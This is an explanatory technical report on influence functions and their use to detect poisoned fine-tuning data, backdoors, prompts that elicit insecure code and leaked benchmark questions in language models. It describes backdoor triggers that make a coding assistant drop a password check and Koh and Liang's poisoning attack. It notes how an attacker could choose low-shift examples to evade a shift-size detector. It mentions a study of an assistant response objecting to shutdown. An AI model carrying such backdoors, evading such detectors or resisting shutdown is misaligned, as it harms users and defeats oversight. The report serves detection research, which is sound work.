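# Influence functions as a measure of parameter shift, and their use to detect contaminated data and prompts in language models

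## Background: how examples move a model, and what contamination means

An influence function estimates how a trained statistical model would change if one example in its training data counted slightly more. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to study how much single observations can affect a result. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have applied it to neural networks, mostly to investigate which training examples led to a given output. Some now use it to look for contamination, a term that covers planted training examples, prompts that cause a model to write insecure code, and exam questions accidentally included in a model's training text. They hope to identify bad examples by how much each one changes the model, but a harmless example can change it just as much if it is long, rare or difficult to predict.

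### Loss, gradients and fine-tuning

A language model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often several billion of them. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that actually come next get high probabilities.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. This is about 0.69 if the probability was one half, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and close to zero if it was nearly one. The loss on a whole text is the total over its tokens. Many programs use the average, but *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses the sum because its mathematics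 holds only for the sum. This choice matters for detection because, under a sum, a text of 1,000 tokens has about ten times the loss of an equally predictable text of 100, and it will usually shift the parameters more too.

An example's pull on the model is its gradient, a list with one entry per parameter, each giving how fast the loss on the example would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving all the parameters a short way against the gradient lowers the loss. The gradient is close to zero when the model already gives the right token a probability near one, and usually large when it gives that token a tiny probability. A surprising text therefore pulls harder than a routine one, whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

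Training repeats small steps of this kind a great many times. At each step, the program averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Pretraining does this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller set, perhaps a few thousand conversations or pieces of code, to give the model a particular style or skill. Each example in a small set has more effect on the model, which is one reason fine-tuning data are an attractive target for attackers.

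When training converges, the gradients of the individual examples cancel out, though each is still nonzero. Giving one example slightly more weight upsets this balance, and the parameters shift to a new point where the weighted gradients cancel.

How far an example moves the parameters depends on the rest of the training data. Suppose a coding model has trained on a million Python functions and a dozen programs in some obscure language. A change to the parameters that disturbs the Python predictions raises the loss on a million examples, so even a strong pull in that direction moves the parameters only a little. A change that affects only the obscure language barely raises the total loss, so a weak pull can move them a long way. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, captures this difference as curvature, which is how steeply the loss climbs for a move in each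 direction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, describe its role as the "resistance" of the other training points.

An influence function estimates how a model's parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more. The direct way to find out is to change the example's weight, retrain the model and compare the parameters, but doing this for every example would take too much computation with a large model. The influence function replaces the retraining with a calculation. It takes the gradient of the example's loss at the current parameters, reverses its sign, and multiplies it by the inverse of the Hessian. This multiplication scales the gradient down in directions where moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the other data, and up in directions where it would not. The result is a parameter shift, an estimated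 change for every parameter.

### From robust statistics to language models

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of procedures that a few extreme observations cannot badly distort. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, examined what he called "essentially the first derivative of an estimator", an estimator being any rule that turns data into a number. For example, the values 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 have a mean and median of 6. Adding a sixth value of 60 raises the mean to 15 but the median only to 6.5. For the mean, the influence of a new value is its distance from the old mean, here 54. The new value has a fifth of the combined weight of the original five, so the estimated shift is 54 divided by 5, or 10.8, while the true shift is 9. The estimate is too large because it treats the effect as proportional to the added weight, which is accurate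 only when that weight is small. With a thousand old values instead of five, the estimated and true shifts would agree to about one part in a thousand. Statisticians would also call the 60 contamination, even if it came from an accident such as a misplaced decimal point.

Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, applied the idea to regression, the fitting of a line or surface to data. They warned that a few cases can sway the fit so much that it reflects the oddities of those cases more than the overall relationship. Their example came from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida. The analyst still had to decide whether an influential case was useful for the problem at hand and what to do with it. Cook (1986) later questioned whether Hampel's derivative was the right foundation for this sort of work. He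 wrote that it had helped in designing robust estimators but "may be more of a hindrance than a help" for diagnostics that vary the weight of single cases, since it depends on the true distribution behind the data.

These were small problems; the 1980 paper worked with as few as 24 cases and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning with techniques that never write out the full Hessian. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of removing a training image and retraining. For a small neural network that had not finished training, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86. That network had only 2,616 parameters, because repeatedly retraining a larger one would have taken too much computation.

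Two of their experiments are directly relevant to contamination. In the first, they flipped the labels on a random 10% of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam, then ranked the emails by self-influence, which is each email's influence on its own loss. Checking the emails in that order repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss first or checking at random.

The other experiment gives reason for caution about treating such a ranking as a list of bad records. Koh and Liang trained a model on records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing most of the children who had not returned. Only four children remained, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model misjudged many children in the test data. For one such error, the four training children had influence scores 30 to 40 times as high as those of the next most influential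 patients. None of the four records was false; they had so much influence because the training data contained hardly any others like them.

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Until then, the largest models studied this way were image models with 300 million. They looked for the pretraining texts that most raised the probability of a given response, including one in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts shared only words with that response, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top texts shared its theme, and included a scene with the computer Hal from the *Space Odyssey* novels and a story about a man close to death in the desert. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that they studied only pretrained models, used only some of each model's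 layers, and searched only a fraction of the training text. The restriction to pretrained models matters most for this report because poisoned data often enter during fine-tuning.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later tested the method on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that it did poorly in most settings. They attributed this partly to errors in approximating the Hessian and to fine-tuning that may not have converged. They also gave a more basic reason, that a model's parameters can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour. If that is right, a better approximation will not fix a detector that measures only how far the parameters would move.

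Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Under the Influence*. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact, confirmed that the models learned it from those sentences, and tested whether influence scores identified them. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. This limits the scores' use in an investigation, because a high-scoring example may only be related to the ones the model learned from.

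### Three meanings of contamination

**Poisoned training data** contains examples that an attacker has inserted or altered to teach the model a behaviour the attacker chose. The attacker could be a supplier of fine-tuning data, a contractor who writes examples, or a stranger who publishes code where developers are likely to collect it. Often the aim is to create a backdoor, which makes the model behave as the attacker wants only when a prompt contains a certain phrase or pattern, called the trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound login code unless the request includes an odd string of words, in which case it leaves out the password check. Ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor because testers have no reason to type the trigger.

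Koh and Liang showed that attackers can also use influence functions. They took an image classifier that told dogs from fish and, for each of 591 test images that it classified correctly, looked for an imperceptible change to one training image that would make it misclassify the test image. They succeeded for 335 of them, or 57%, and by altering ten training images per target they could flip all but one. They retrained only the classifier's last layer, on 1,800 images, which favoured the attack, and they expected it to get harder with more data. Altering ambiguous training images worked well because the model's loss on them was already high. This makes defence harder, since ambiguous images are also among the clean examples that a detector is most likely to flag.

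With poisoned data, the model has usually trained on the suspect example before anyone computes its influence, so the calculation estimates what the example did to the model. A developer may also screen a new dataset before training on it, and the same calculation then predicts the effect of each example.

**Prompts that elicit insecure code.** In *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026) use "contaminated" to describe incoming prompts that lead a coding model to write code with a security hole, such as a missing authorization check or a database query that includes user input without checking it. These prompts may come from a malicious user or from someone who has planted text where a coding assistant will read it. The model has never trained on them, and its parameters don't change, so the researchers consider how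 the parameters would shift if the model trained on its own answer. They compare the size of this hypothetical shift across a batch of prompts with its size for prompts they know to be benign.

Quinzan and colleagues count a prompt as bad if the response contains a security weakness that a benign answer to the same task would not. The comparison is necessary because coding models write insecure code even when the prompt is harmless, so a vulnerability alone is poor evidence of a hostile prompt. Quinzan and colleagues cite work by Pearce and colleagues in which roughly 40% of the completions by GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, had exploitable vulnerabilities in scenarios chosen for their security relevance.

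**Leaked test questions.** Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. If the training data included the questions or close copies of them, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. This often happens by accident, because people post benchmark questions on websites and discuss them in forums, and the programs that gather training text collect those pages. A developer could also include the questions deliberately to raise a model's score. The text itself is harmless, and the open question is whether the model trained on it.

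Leaked questions may produce smaller parameter shifts than unseen ones. A model that has memorised a question predicts it well, so the loss and the gradient are small. A rule that flags large shifts is reasonable for poisoned data, but it could miss leaked questions.

### How to score a detector

Suppose that a fine-tuning set has 1,000 examples and 33 of them are poisoned. The base rate, the share of bad cases before anyone has looked, is 3.3%. A detector gives every example a score, and an analyst flags the 50 highest. Say that 25 of those turn out to be poisoned:

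| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| Clean | 25 | 942 | 967 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 25 of 50, or 50%. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flagged, 25 of 33, or 76%. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flagged, 25 of 967, or 2.6%. The detector does much better than chance, since 50 examples picked at random would have included only one or two poisoned ones. Eight poisoned examples remain in the set, and we can't tell from these numbers whether eight are enough to implant a backdoor.

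Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 3 of the 1,000 examples are poisoned, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate catches about two of them and still raises about 26 false alarms, so its precision falls to around 8%. With 330 poisoned examples, it would be above 90%. Experimenters choose the base rate when they build a test set, but someone checking a real dataset doesn't know it, and it may well be zero.

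Many studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned example a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that clean examples tend to score higher than poisoned ones. Because the AUROC averages over all pairs, it can be high even when the top-ranked examples are all clean. For example, a detector might rank 50 clean but very unusual examples first, then all 33 poisoned ones, then the other 917 clean ones. Its AUROC would be 917/967, or about 0.95, but an analyst who inspected the first 50 examples would find no poison.

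## The parameter-shift formula and the numbers read from it

For each example, the influence calculation estimates a change in every model parameter. Analysts have several ways to reduce these changes to the single number a detector needs, and two of these can rank the same pair of examples in opposite orders.

### Deriving the shift

Let J(θ) stand for the average loss on the training data when the parameters have the values θ, and let θ̂ be the values at which J is lowest. An analyst now adds an example z with a small weight ε, so that training would minimise

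J(θ) + ε L(z, θ),

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. With n training examples, a weight of 1/n corresponds to adding one copy of z, and a weight of −1/n to removing a copy that is already there. The lowest point moves from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ, and the aim is to find Δ without retraining.

At the lowest point of a smooth function the gradient, written ∇, is zero. The new parameters therefore satisfy

∇J(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

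If Δ is small, each gradient is roughly its value at θ̂ plus its rate of change times Δ. For J, the value at θ̂ is zero and the rate of change is the Hessian H, so the first term becomes HΔ. The second term becomes εg, where g is the gradient of the loss on z at θ̂, plus a correction that contains both ε and Δ. As the product of two small quantities, that correction is much smaller than the rest, and the derivation drops it. What remains is

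HΔ + εg ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹g.

Koh and Liang give essentially this derivation and describe it as not fully rigorous. The derivation requires parameters that minimise the training loss and an invertible Hessian. Large neural networks seldom meet these conditions exactly.

In the earlier example of a mean, the estimated shift was 10.8 instead of the true 9 because the formula drops the correction. The mean is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(x − θ)², and the Hessian of that average is 1. The correction raises the Hessian to 1.2, and 10.8 divided by 1.2 is 9. The correction is negligible when an example adds little to the curvature that the other data supply. It matters more for a rare example, whose shift the formula can overstate because it ignores the curvature that the example itself would add.

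The estimate is proportional to both ε and g, so the shifts from several examples add up. Many poisoned examples that shift the parameters in the same direction can therefore have a large combined effect even if each has a small one. The shifts from two clean examples with opposite gradients cancel out, however large they are. Koh and Liang use this additivity to estimate the effect of replacing z with a changed version, which moves the parameters by the difference between the two shifts.

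### Shift size, signed influence and self-influence

An invented model with two parameters illustrates the formula. Its Hessian H is the diagonal matrix diag(10, 0.1), so changing the first parameter raises the training loss a hundred times as much as changing the second by the same amount. Multiplying a gradient by H⁻¹ divides each entry by the curvature in that direction. Example a has the gradient (1, 0), and example b has (0, 1). The weight ε is 1, which is far too large for a real calculation but keeps the numbers simple. Example a then shifts the parameters by (−0.1, 0), and example b shifts them by (0, −10).

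**Shift size** is the length of the shift, ε‖H⁻¹g‖. It estimates how far the parameters would move, and an analyst can compute it without choosing a behaviour to study. Here it is 0.1 for a and 10 for b. The two gradients are equally long, so the difference comes entirely from the curvature. Length usually means the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Quinzan and colleagues also tried the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, and found that their detector behaved almost identically with either.

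**Signed influence** estimates how the shift would change a chosen target, which can be any smooth function of the parameters, such as the loss on one output. If q is the target's gradient, the estimated change is −ε qᵀH⁻¹g, which multiplies each entry of the shift by the matching entry of q and adds the results. If q is (1, 0.05), the target depends twenty times as strongly on the first parameter as on the second, and the signed influence is −0.1 for a and −0.5 for b. If the target is the loss on an output, both examples make the output more likely, and b lowers the loss five times as much as a. b ranks first because it moves the second parameter so far, even though the target depends only weakly on that parameter.

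The sign convention varies between papers. Here, as in Koh and Liang, a negative score means that more weight on the example lowers the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate the effect of removing the example, so their sign is reversed and a helpful example has a positive score.

Koh and Liang tested whether signed influence needs both the curvature and the size of the training gradient. They used a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, where an image's gradient is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. Leaving out this probability made many well-classified images look far more influential than they were. Leaving out the curvature term H⁻¹ made every training 7 appear to help with a test 7, when many did harm.

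**Self-influence** takes the example's own loss as the target. By convention it omits the weight and the minus sign, leaving gᵀH⁻¹g, which cannot be negative at a true minimum. It estimates how strongly the model's loss on an example depends on training on that example. Koh and Liang used it to search for mislabelled emails because it needs no test data. Self-influence is 0.1 for example a and 10 for example b.

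These equal the shift sizes only because each gradient has length 1 and lies along one axis. A third example, c, has the gradient (10, 0), which points in the same direction as a's but is ten times as long. Its shift is (−1, 0), so its shift size is 1, while its self-influence is 10 × 10/10 = 10. Examples b and c have the same self-influence, though b moves the parameters ten times as far.

Both b and c raise the loss on the rest of the data by about the same amount. Moving the parameters by Δ away from the minimum raises the old training loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, or half of ε² times the self-influence. For b this is ½ × 0.1 × 10² = 5, and for c it is ½ × 10 × 1² = 5. For a it is only 0.05. Statisticians have long measured influence this way. Cook, Pena and Weisberg's *The Likelihood Displacement* proposed a quantity based on how much worse the shifted parameters fit the data as a unifying principle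 for influence measures. For small shifts, this quantity is proportional to self-influence.

Shift size depends both on how much the model must give up to fit an example and on how flat the loss is in the direction the example pulls the parameters. Rare examples tend to pull in flat directions. Quinzan and colleagues interpret a large shift to mean that the model could fit the example only by giving up predictions that it otherwise makes consistently. In the two-parameter model, fitting b requires giving up as much as fitting c, but b has a much larger shift because moving the second parameter raises the loss very little. This is close to the opposite of what their interpretation suggests, and self-influence fits that interpretation better.

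### Relative influence

The ranking of b over a is a small example of a problem researchers met when they used influence functions to explain predictions. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) observed in *RelatIF* that the most influential training examples were often outliers or mislabelled, and that the same few came up for many unrelated predictions. An outlier moves the parameters so far that it affects almost every prediction a little, so it is not much use for explaining any particular one.

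They limited how much the model as a whole may change. If the parameters may move by at most a distance δ, an example can have a weight of at most δ/‖H⁻¹g‖, so an example with a long shift gets a small weight. Its effect on the target is proportional to its weight, so the largest effect it can have is δ|qᵀH⁻¹g|/‖H⁻¹g‖. To find the example with the greatest effect under this limit, the analyst divides each influence score by the length of the shift. This ranks examples only by the angle between their shift and the target's gradient.

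Barshan and colleagues also derived a second version, which limits the expected squared change in the loss on outputs drawn from the model itself. It divides by the square root of self-influence. Both versions reverse the order of a and b, though by different margins:

| Example | Gradient | Shift size | Self-influence | Signed influence | Divided by shift size | Divided by √self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
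| a | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | −0.32 |
| b | (0, 1) | 10 | 10 | −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.16 |
| c | (10, 0) | 1 | 10 | −1 | −1 | −0.32 |

Example a scores twenty times as high as b under the first version and twice as high under the second. Examples a and c score the same under either version because they pull in the same direction and differ only in strength.

Barshan and colleagues found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Ordinary influence selected 2,704 different training images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.17. Relative influence, which divides influence by the size of the parameter shift, selected 8,582 different images with an average probability of 0.93. They also removed the top training image for each of 100 test images and retrained the model. Removing the images selected by ordinary influence changed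 the test loss by 0.0106 on average and moved the parameters by 0.039. Removing those selected by relative influence changed the test loss by 0.0084 and moved the parameters by only 0.004. The difference in test loss between the two methods was well within measurement error.

This changes the explanations for a classifier that identifies the language of surnames. The classifier correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. For this prediction, ordinary influence returned names such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai", which are Russian but which the model had mistaken for Japanese. Relative influence returned "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and other names with the same ending as "Vasyukov".

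Researchers now use this kind of correction on language models. Sindlinger and colleagues adjust gradients for curvature and then rescale them to equal length, so that a few very large ones do not dominate. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divide by the square root of self-influence to look for sentences that teach a grammatical rule without containing an instance of it. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences of this kind, about 2.5% of the training text, and retrained the models. For every phenomenon and in all five models, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points, so the high-scoring sentences affected what the models learned. The control groups were random sentences, sentences with similar vocabulary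 and direct instances of the rule. None was chosen by influence alone, so the experiment does not show how much the division contributed.

Quinzan and colleagues use the length of the shift, which Barshan and colleagues divide out, as their signal. They expect prompts that elicit insecure code to produce responses unlike most of the model's training data, and they expect such responses to have long shifts. The two approaches are compatible. Barshan and colleagues wanted an explanation that a user would find convincing, and they noted that a data scientist whose dataset contains spurious samples may well want to see both lists. But their results add to the evidence that unusual or mislabelled examples can have long shifts without any tampering.

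The relative-influence correction doesn't work for a detector that uses only shift size, because dividing every shift by its own length gives every example a score of 1. The correction requires a target, and an analyst looking for an unknown attack does not have one. Someone who has already seen the model misbehave can use the bad output as the target and rank the training data by relative influence.

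An attacker who knows about the detector might also prefer examples like a. Five copies of a, each with a shift size of 0.1, would lower the target by 0.5, as much as one copy of b, but their combined shift would be 0.5 instead of 10. The formula does not rule out such examples, but whether real attackers can find them depends on the model and the behaviour they want.

Relative influence has the opposite weakness of overrating examples with small gradients. An example with the gradient (0.001, 0) gets the same relative score as example a, although its effect on the model is a thousand times smaller. A text that the model already predicts almost perfectly could therefore rank first while contributing almost nothing. It seems sensible to check the undivided score as well before attributing a behaviour to such a text.

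### Damping and the choice of units

In practice, analysts add a small positive number to the diagonal of the Hessian before inverting it. This damping makes the inversion possible when some directions are flat or curve downwards, but it also changes the scores. With damping of 0.1, the curvatures in the example become 10.1 and 0.2. The shift size of a barely changes, from 0.1 to about 0.099, while b's halves, from 10 to 5. Damping mostly affects the flat directions, which also produce the longest shifts.

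More damping can change the order. At a damping of 0.1, b still has a larger signed influence than a (0.25 against 0.099), but a has the larger influence once the damping exceeds about 0.42. With very heavy damping, the curvature hardly matters, and the score reduces to gradient similarity, the plain product of the two gradients. Koh and Liang used damping of 0.01 for a neural network that had not converged. Barshan and colleagues used 0.1 for an image classifier and 0.001 for the classifier of surnames. The effect of each value depends on the curvature it is added to.

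Shift size also depends on how the parameters are scaled, a problem that would remain even if analysts could compute the Hessian exactly. Suppose an engineer rewrites the two-parameter model so that it stores the second parameter at a tenth of its old value and multiplies it by ten in every calculation. The model's output is the same for every input, but a step of 1 in the new parameter has the effect of a step of 10 in the old one. The gradient in that direction therefore grows tenfold and the curvature a hundredfold, so the gradient of b becomes (0, 10) and the second curvature becomes 10. The shift size of b falls from 10 to 10/10 = 1, while its self-influence is still 10 × 10/10 = 10.

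| Scores for example b | Shift size | Self-influence | Signed influence | Divided by shift size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 10 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Original, damping 0.1 | 5 | 5 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Rescaled model | 1 | 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rescaled, damping 0.1 | 0.99 | 9.9 | −0.495 | −0.5 |

Without damping, signed influence also stays the same, because it measures a change in the target, which does not depend on the parameters' units. The first version of relative influence does depend on them, and its score for b grows tenfold. Storing the second parameter at a thousandth of its value would shrink the shift size of b to 0.01, below that of a, and so reverse their order even though the model behaves identically. Damping makes even the stable measures depend on the units. With damping of 0.1, the self-influence of b is 5 in the original model and 9.9 in the rescaled one,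 because the damping equals the curvature of 0.1 in the original but is only a hundredth of the curvature of 10 after rescaling.

Statisticians have met this problem with a standard measure of robustness, the gross-error sensitivity, which *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) defines as the largest absolute value that the influence function can take for any observation. When an estimator has several parameters, the natural extension is the largest possible length of the influence vector. *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models* (2014) points out that rescaling a single parameter changes this measure, and adopts a "self-standardized" sensitivity instead. The formula in *Robust Inference for Non-Linear Regression Models with Applications in Enzyme Kinetics* (2024) divides out the estimator's covariance, which describes how precisely the data determine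 each parameter. For ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting with a correct model, that covariance is proportional to H⁻¹, and the standardised length of an influence vector is then the square root of self-influence. The shift from b is a hundred times as long as the shift from a, but the data determine the second parameter ten times less precisely. By the standardised measure, b is therefore only ten times as influential, at 3.2 against 0.32.

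*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) treats a similar problem with measures of how flat a network's loss is. These measures change with the parametrisation unless they include a metric, a rule for measuring distance that changes along with the parameters. An analyst could likewise preserve the old shift sizes by converting every new shift back into the old units, but would still have to choose which version of the model has the right units. The outputs can't be used to make that choice because they are the same in every version. Using the curvature as the metric avoids the choice and again leads to self-influence.

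Neural networks allow many such rescalings. A common kind of unit passes positive inputs on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a network of these units, doubling all the weights leading into a layer and halving all those leading out of it leaves every output the same. The shifts of the incoming weights double and those of the outgoing weights halve, so the total over both can rise or fall, and so can each layer's share of it. If one layer accounts for most of an example's shift size, this may reflect the scale of that layer's weights and be little evidence of where the example has its main effect.

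Shift sizes from different models are not directly comparable. A value of 5 may be ordinary in one model and extreme in another, so a threshold chosen for one does not carry over to the other. Quinzan and colleagues therefore compare incoming prompts with benign ones scored on the same model. They also adjust the damping to each model because the scale of the curvature differs, using a minimum of 0.001 for two of their three models and 0.01 for the third. Further fine-tuning changes both the gradients and the curvature, so anyone using such a detector should recompute the benign scores after every update.

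## What the formula assumes, and what it estimates when the assumptions fail

The parameter-shift formula can be computed for any model and example, even when its assumptions fail. It assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the Hessian is positive definite, and that the change in the example's weight is tiny. It also assumes that training on the same data always gives the same model, and that the effects of different examples are independent. Fine-tuning a language model usually violates all five assumptions, and the estimate then often fails to predict the effect of retraining. It can still be a good estimate of something else, and the choice of what to estimate strongly affects what a detector finds.

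### How fine-tuning breaks the assumptions

The derivation starts from a minimum, where the gradient of the training loss is zero. Developers often fine-tune for only one or two epochs (passes through the data), so some gradient remains. If r is the remaining gradient, the equation for the shift becomes r + HΔ + εg ≈ 0, and its solution is

Δ ≈ −H⁻¹r − εH⁻¹g.

The first part is the movement that more training would cause anyway. It is the same for every example and does not shrink with ε, so it can be much larger than the second part, which is the influence estimate. Someone who removes an example, trains further and compares the parameters may mostly see the effect of the extra training.

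A positive definite Hessian means that the training loss curves upwards in every direction. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has some flat directions, and adapters add more. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, the adapter. Doubling one thin matrix and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. If the thin matrices have rank 16, each adapter has 16², or 256, independent directions of change that preserve the product. Without a penalty on large weights, the loss has zero curvature in these directions at a minimum, so the Hessian has no inverse.

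These directions cause little trouble, because the gradient of any new example is also zero along them, so the damped formula gives a shift of zero. A direction that is flat for the training data but not for the new example causes more trouble. The estimated shift along it is the gradient divided by the damping, so for a given gradient, its length depends only on the damping the analyst chose. An example unlike anything in a small fine-tuning set is likely to have a nonzero gradient along such directions.

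Removing one of n examples changes its weight by 1/n, which is negligible in a pretraining set of billions of texts but not in a fine-tuning set of 500. The approximation gets worse as this change or the resulting parameter shift gets larger. It is therefore least reliable for long or surprising examples in small datasets, the same examples that a detector based on shift size flags.

Fine-tuning runs can all start from the same pretrained model, but the adapter's initial values and the order of the examples are still random. Where the loss is flat, two runs on identical data can end with different parameters, and that difference can be larger than the effect of any single example.

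The last assumption is that examples act separately. An attacker usually plants more than one, and similar poisons can have the same effect, so that removing one changes little. Suppose that a single parameter θ measures the strength of a backdoor, from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete). The clean data add ½θ² to the total loss, and each of nine poisoned examples adds ½(θ − 1)². The total is lowest at θ = 0.9. Removing one poison lowers θ only to 8/9, a change of 0.011, because the other eight keep the backdoor in place. The formula's estimate of 0.01 is close, but it makes each poison look nearly harmless. Removing all nine lowers θ to 0, a change of 0.9, but the formula gives 9 × 0.01 = 0.09. This estimate is a tenth of the actual change because the formula keeps the curvature fixed at 10, while removing the poisons reduces it to 1.

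### The fragility objection

Researchers have tested how much these violations matter by comparing influence estimates with the results of retraining. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) first used a network trained on measurements of iris flowers, which was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They took the test flower with the highest loss and ranked the most influential sixth of the training flowers by their estimated effect on its loss. They then compared this ranking with the one from retraining, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

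The correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature in every direction, and 0.51 when it did not. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making the network deeper also lowered it. These results used an exact Hessian, so calculating the curvature more accurately could not have raised the correlations.

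Basu and colleagues also compared the estimated length of the parameter shift with the distance the parameters moved in retraining. The estimates were much less accurate without weight decay. The rankings by estimated and true length agreed less in deeper networks, and the mismatch was particularly large beyond five layers. This is direct evidence against using the estimated shift size to predict how far retraining moves the parameters, although the networks were tiny and the comparison across depths covered only the most influential examples.

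Basu and colleagues found that retraining was a noisy reference for the large image dataset ImageNet, partly because the model had not fully converged. A poor correlation could therefore reflect a problem with the reference as well as with the estimate. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) returned to these experiments for this reason and examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate influence functions.

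The most important reply came from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They split the discrepancy between the estimate and retraining into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap:** the formula describes a small move from the current parameters, while retraining from scratch may end somewhere else entirely.
- **Proximity gap:** damping penalises distance from the current parameters, and retraining does not.
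- **Non-convergence gap:** retraining includes the effect of training for longer.
- **Linearisation error:** the formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- **Solver error:** software only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

Bae and colleagues measured each part on tasks that ranged from regression to image classification and language modelling. The first three parts accounted for most of the discrepancy on every task. For most networks, the other two were at least ten times smaller. They concluded that the calculation is fairly accurate but estimates a different quantity from the one people had assumed. For the non-convergence gap, they preferred the estimate to retraining, because an investigator wants to know the effect of the example, not of extra training.

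### The proximal Bregman response function

The question that the formula does answer is how the current model would change to fit an example better while staying close to its present predictions and parameters. Bae and colleagues named the answer the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θˢ be the current parameters, whether or not training has converged, and let yᵢ(θ) be the model's outputs on training example i. For an example z with added weight ε, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

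(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(yᵢ(θ), yᵢ(θˢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on its training data. It uses the Bregman divergence, which is the gap between the loss at the new outputs and a straight-line extrapolation from the old ones:

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

For a language model's usual loss, this equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities for the next token, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It does not depend on which token actually came next. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the probability of the first rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If that token is the right one, the ordinary loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, so training would favour the change. The divergence penalises the change by 0.02 whichever token is right. The PBRF therefore does not reward the model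 for improving on its other training data, which removes the effect of further training.

The second term is the loss on the added example, which moves the parameters towards fitting that example. The third term penalises distance from the current parameters, and the damping λ sets the strength of this penalty.

The damped formula follows in a few steps. When ε is zero, only the two penalties remain. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in its outline of the derivation, neither can be negative and both vanish at θˢ. The current parameters are therefore a minimum of this objective even if training stopped early. The gradient of one divergence is

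Jᵢᵀ(∇Lᵢ(yᵢ(θ)) − ∇Lᵢ(yᵢ(θˢ))),

where Jᵢ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Differentiating again gives two parts. One contains the difference in brackets, which is zero at θˢ. The other is JᵢᵀHᵢJᵢ, where Hᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. Its average over the training data is the Gauss-Newton matrix G, and the third term of the objective adds λI. The curvature at θˢ is thus G + λI, and the same first-order argument as before gives

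(G + λI)Δ + εg ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε(G + λI)⁻¹g.

G cannot have negative curvature as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, and a positive λ guarantees that the inverse exists. Researchers were already using this damped form as a practical substitute for the inverse Hessian. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes it as the exact influence for the PBRF instead of an approximation to the classical influence. In the two-parameter model, damping of 0.1 reduced the shift of example b from 10 to 5. The value 5 is the correct first-order answer when the objective includes a penalty on distance, but it is wrong as a forecast of unrestricted retraining.

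The PBRF removes the need for a minimum, a positive definite Hessian and a unique result of training. The formula still assumes that the change in a training example's weight is small, and it adds up the effects of a group of examples as if each acted alone.

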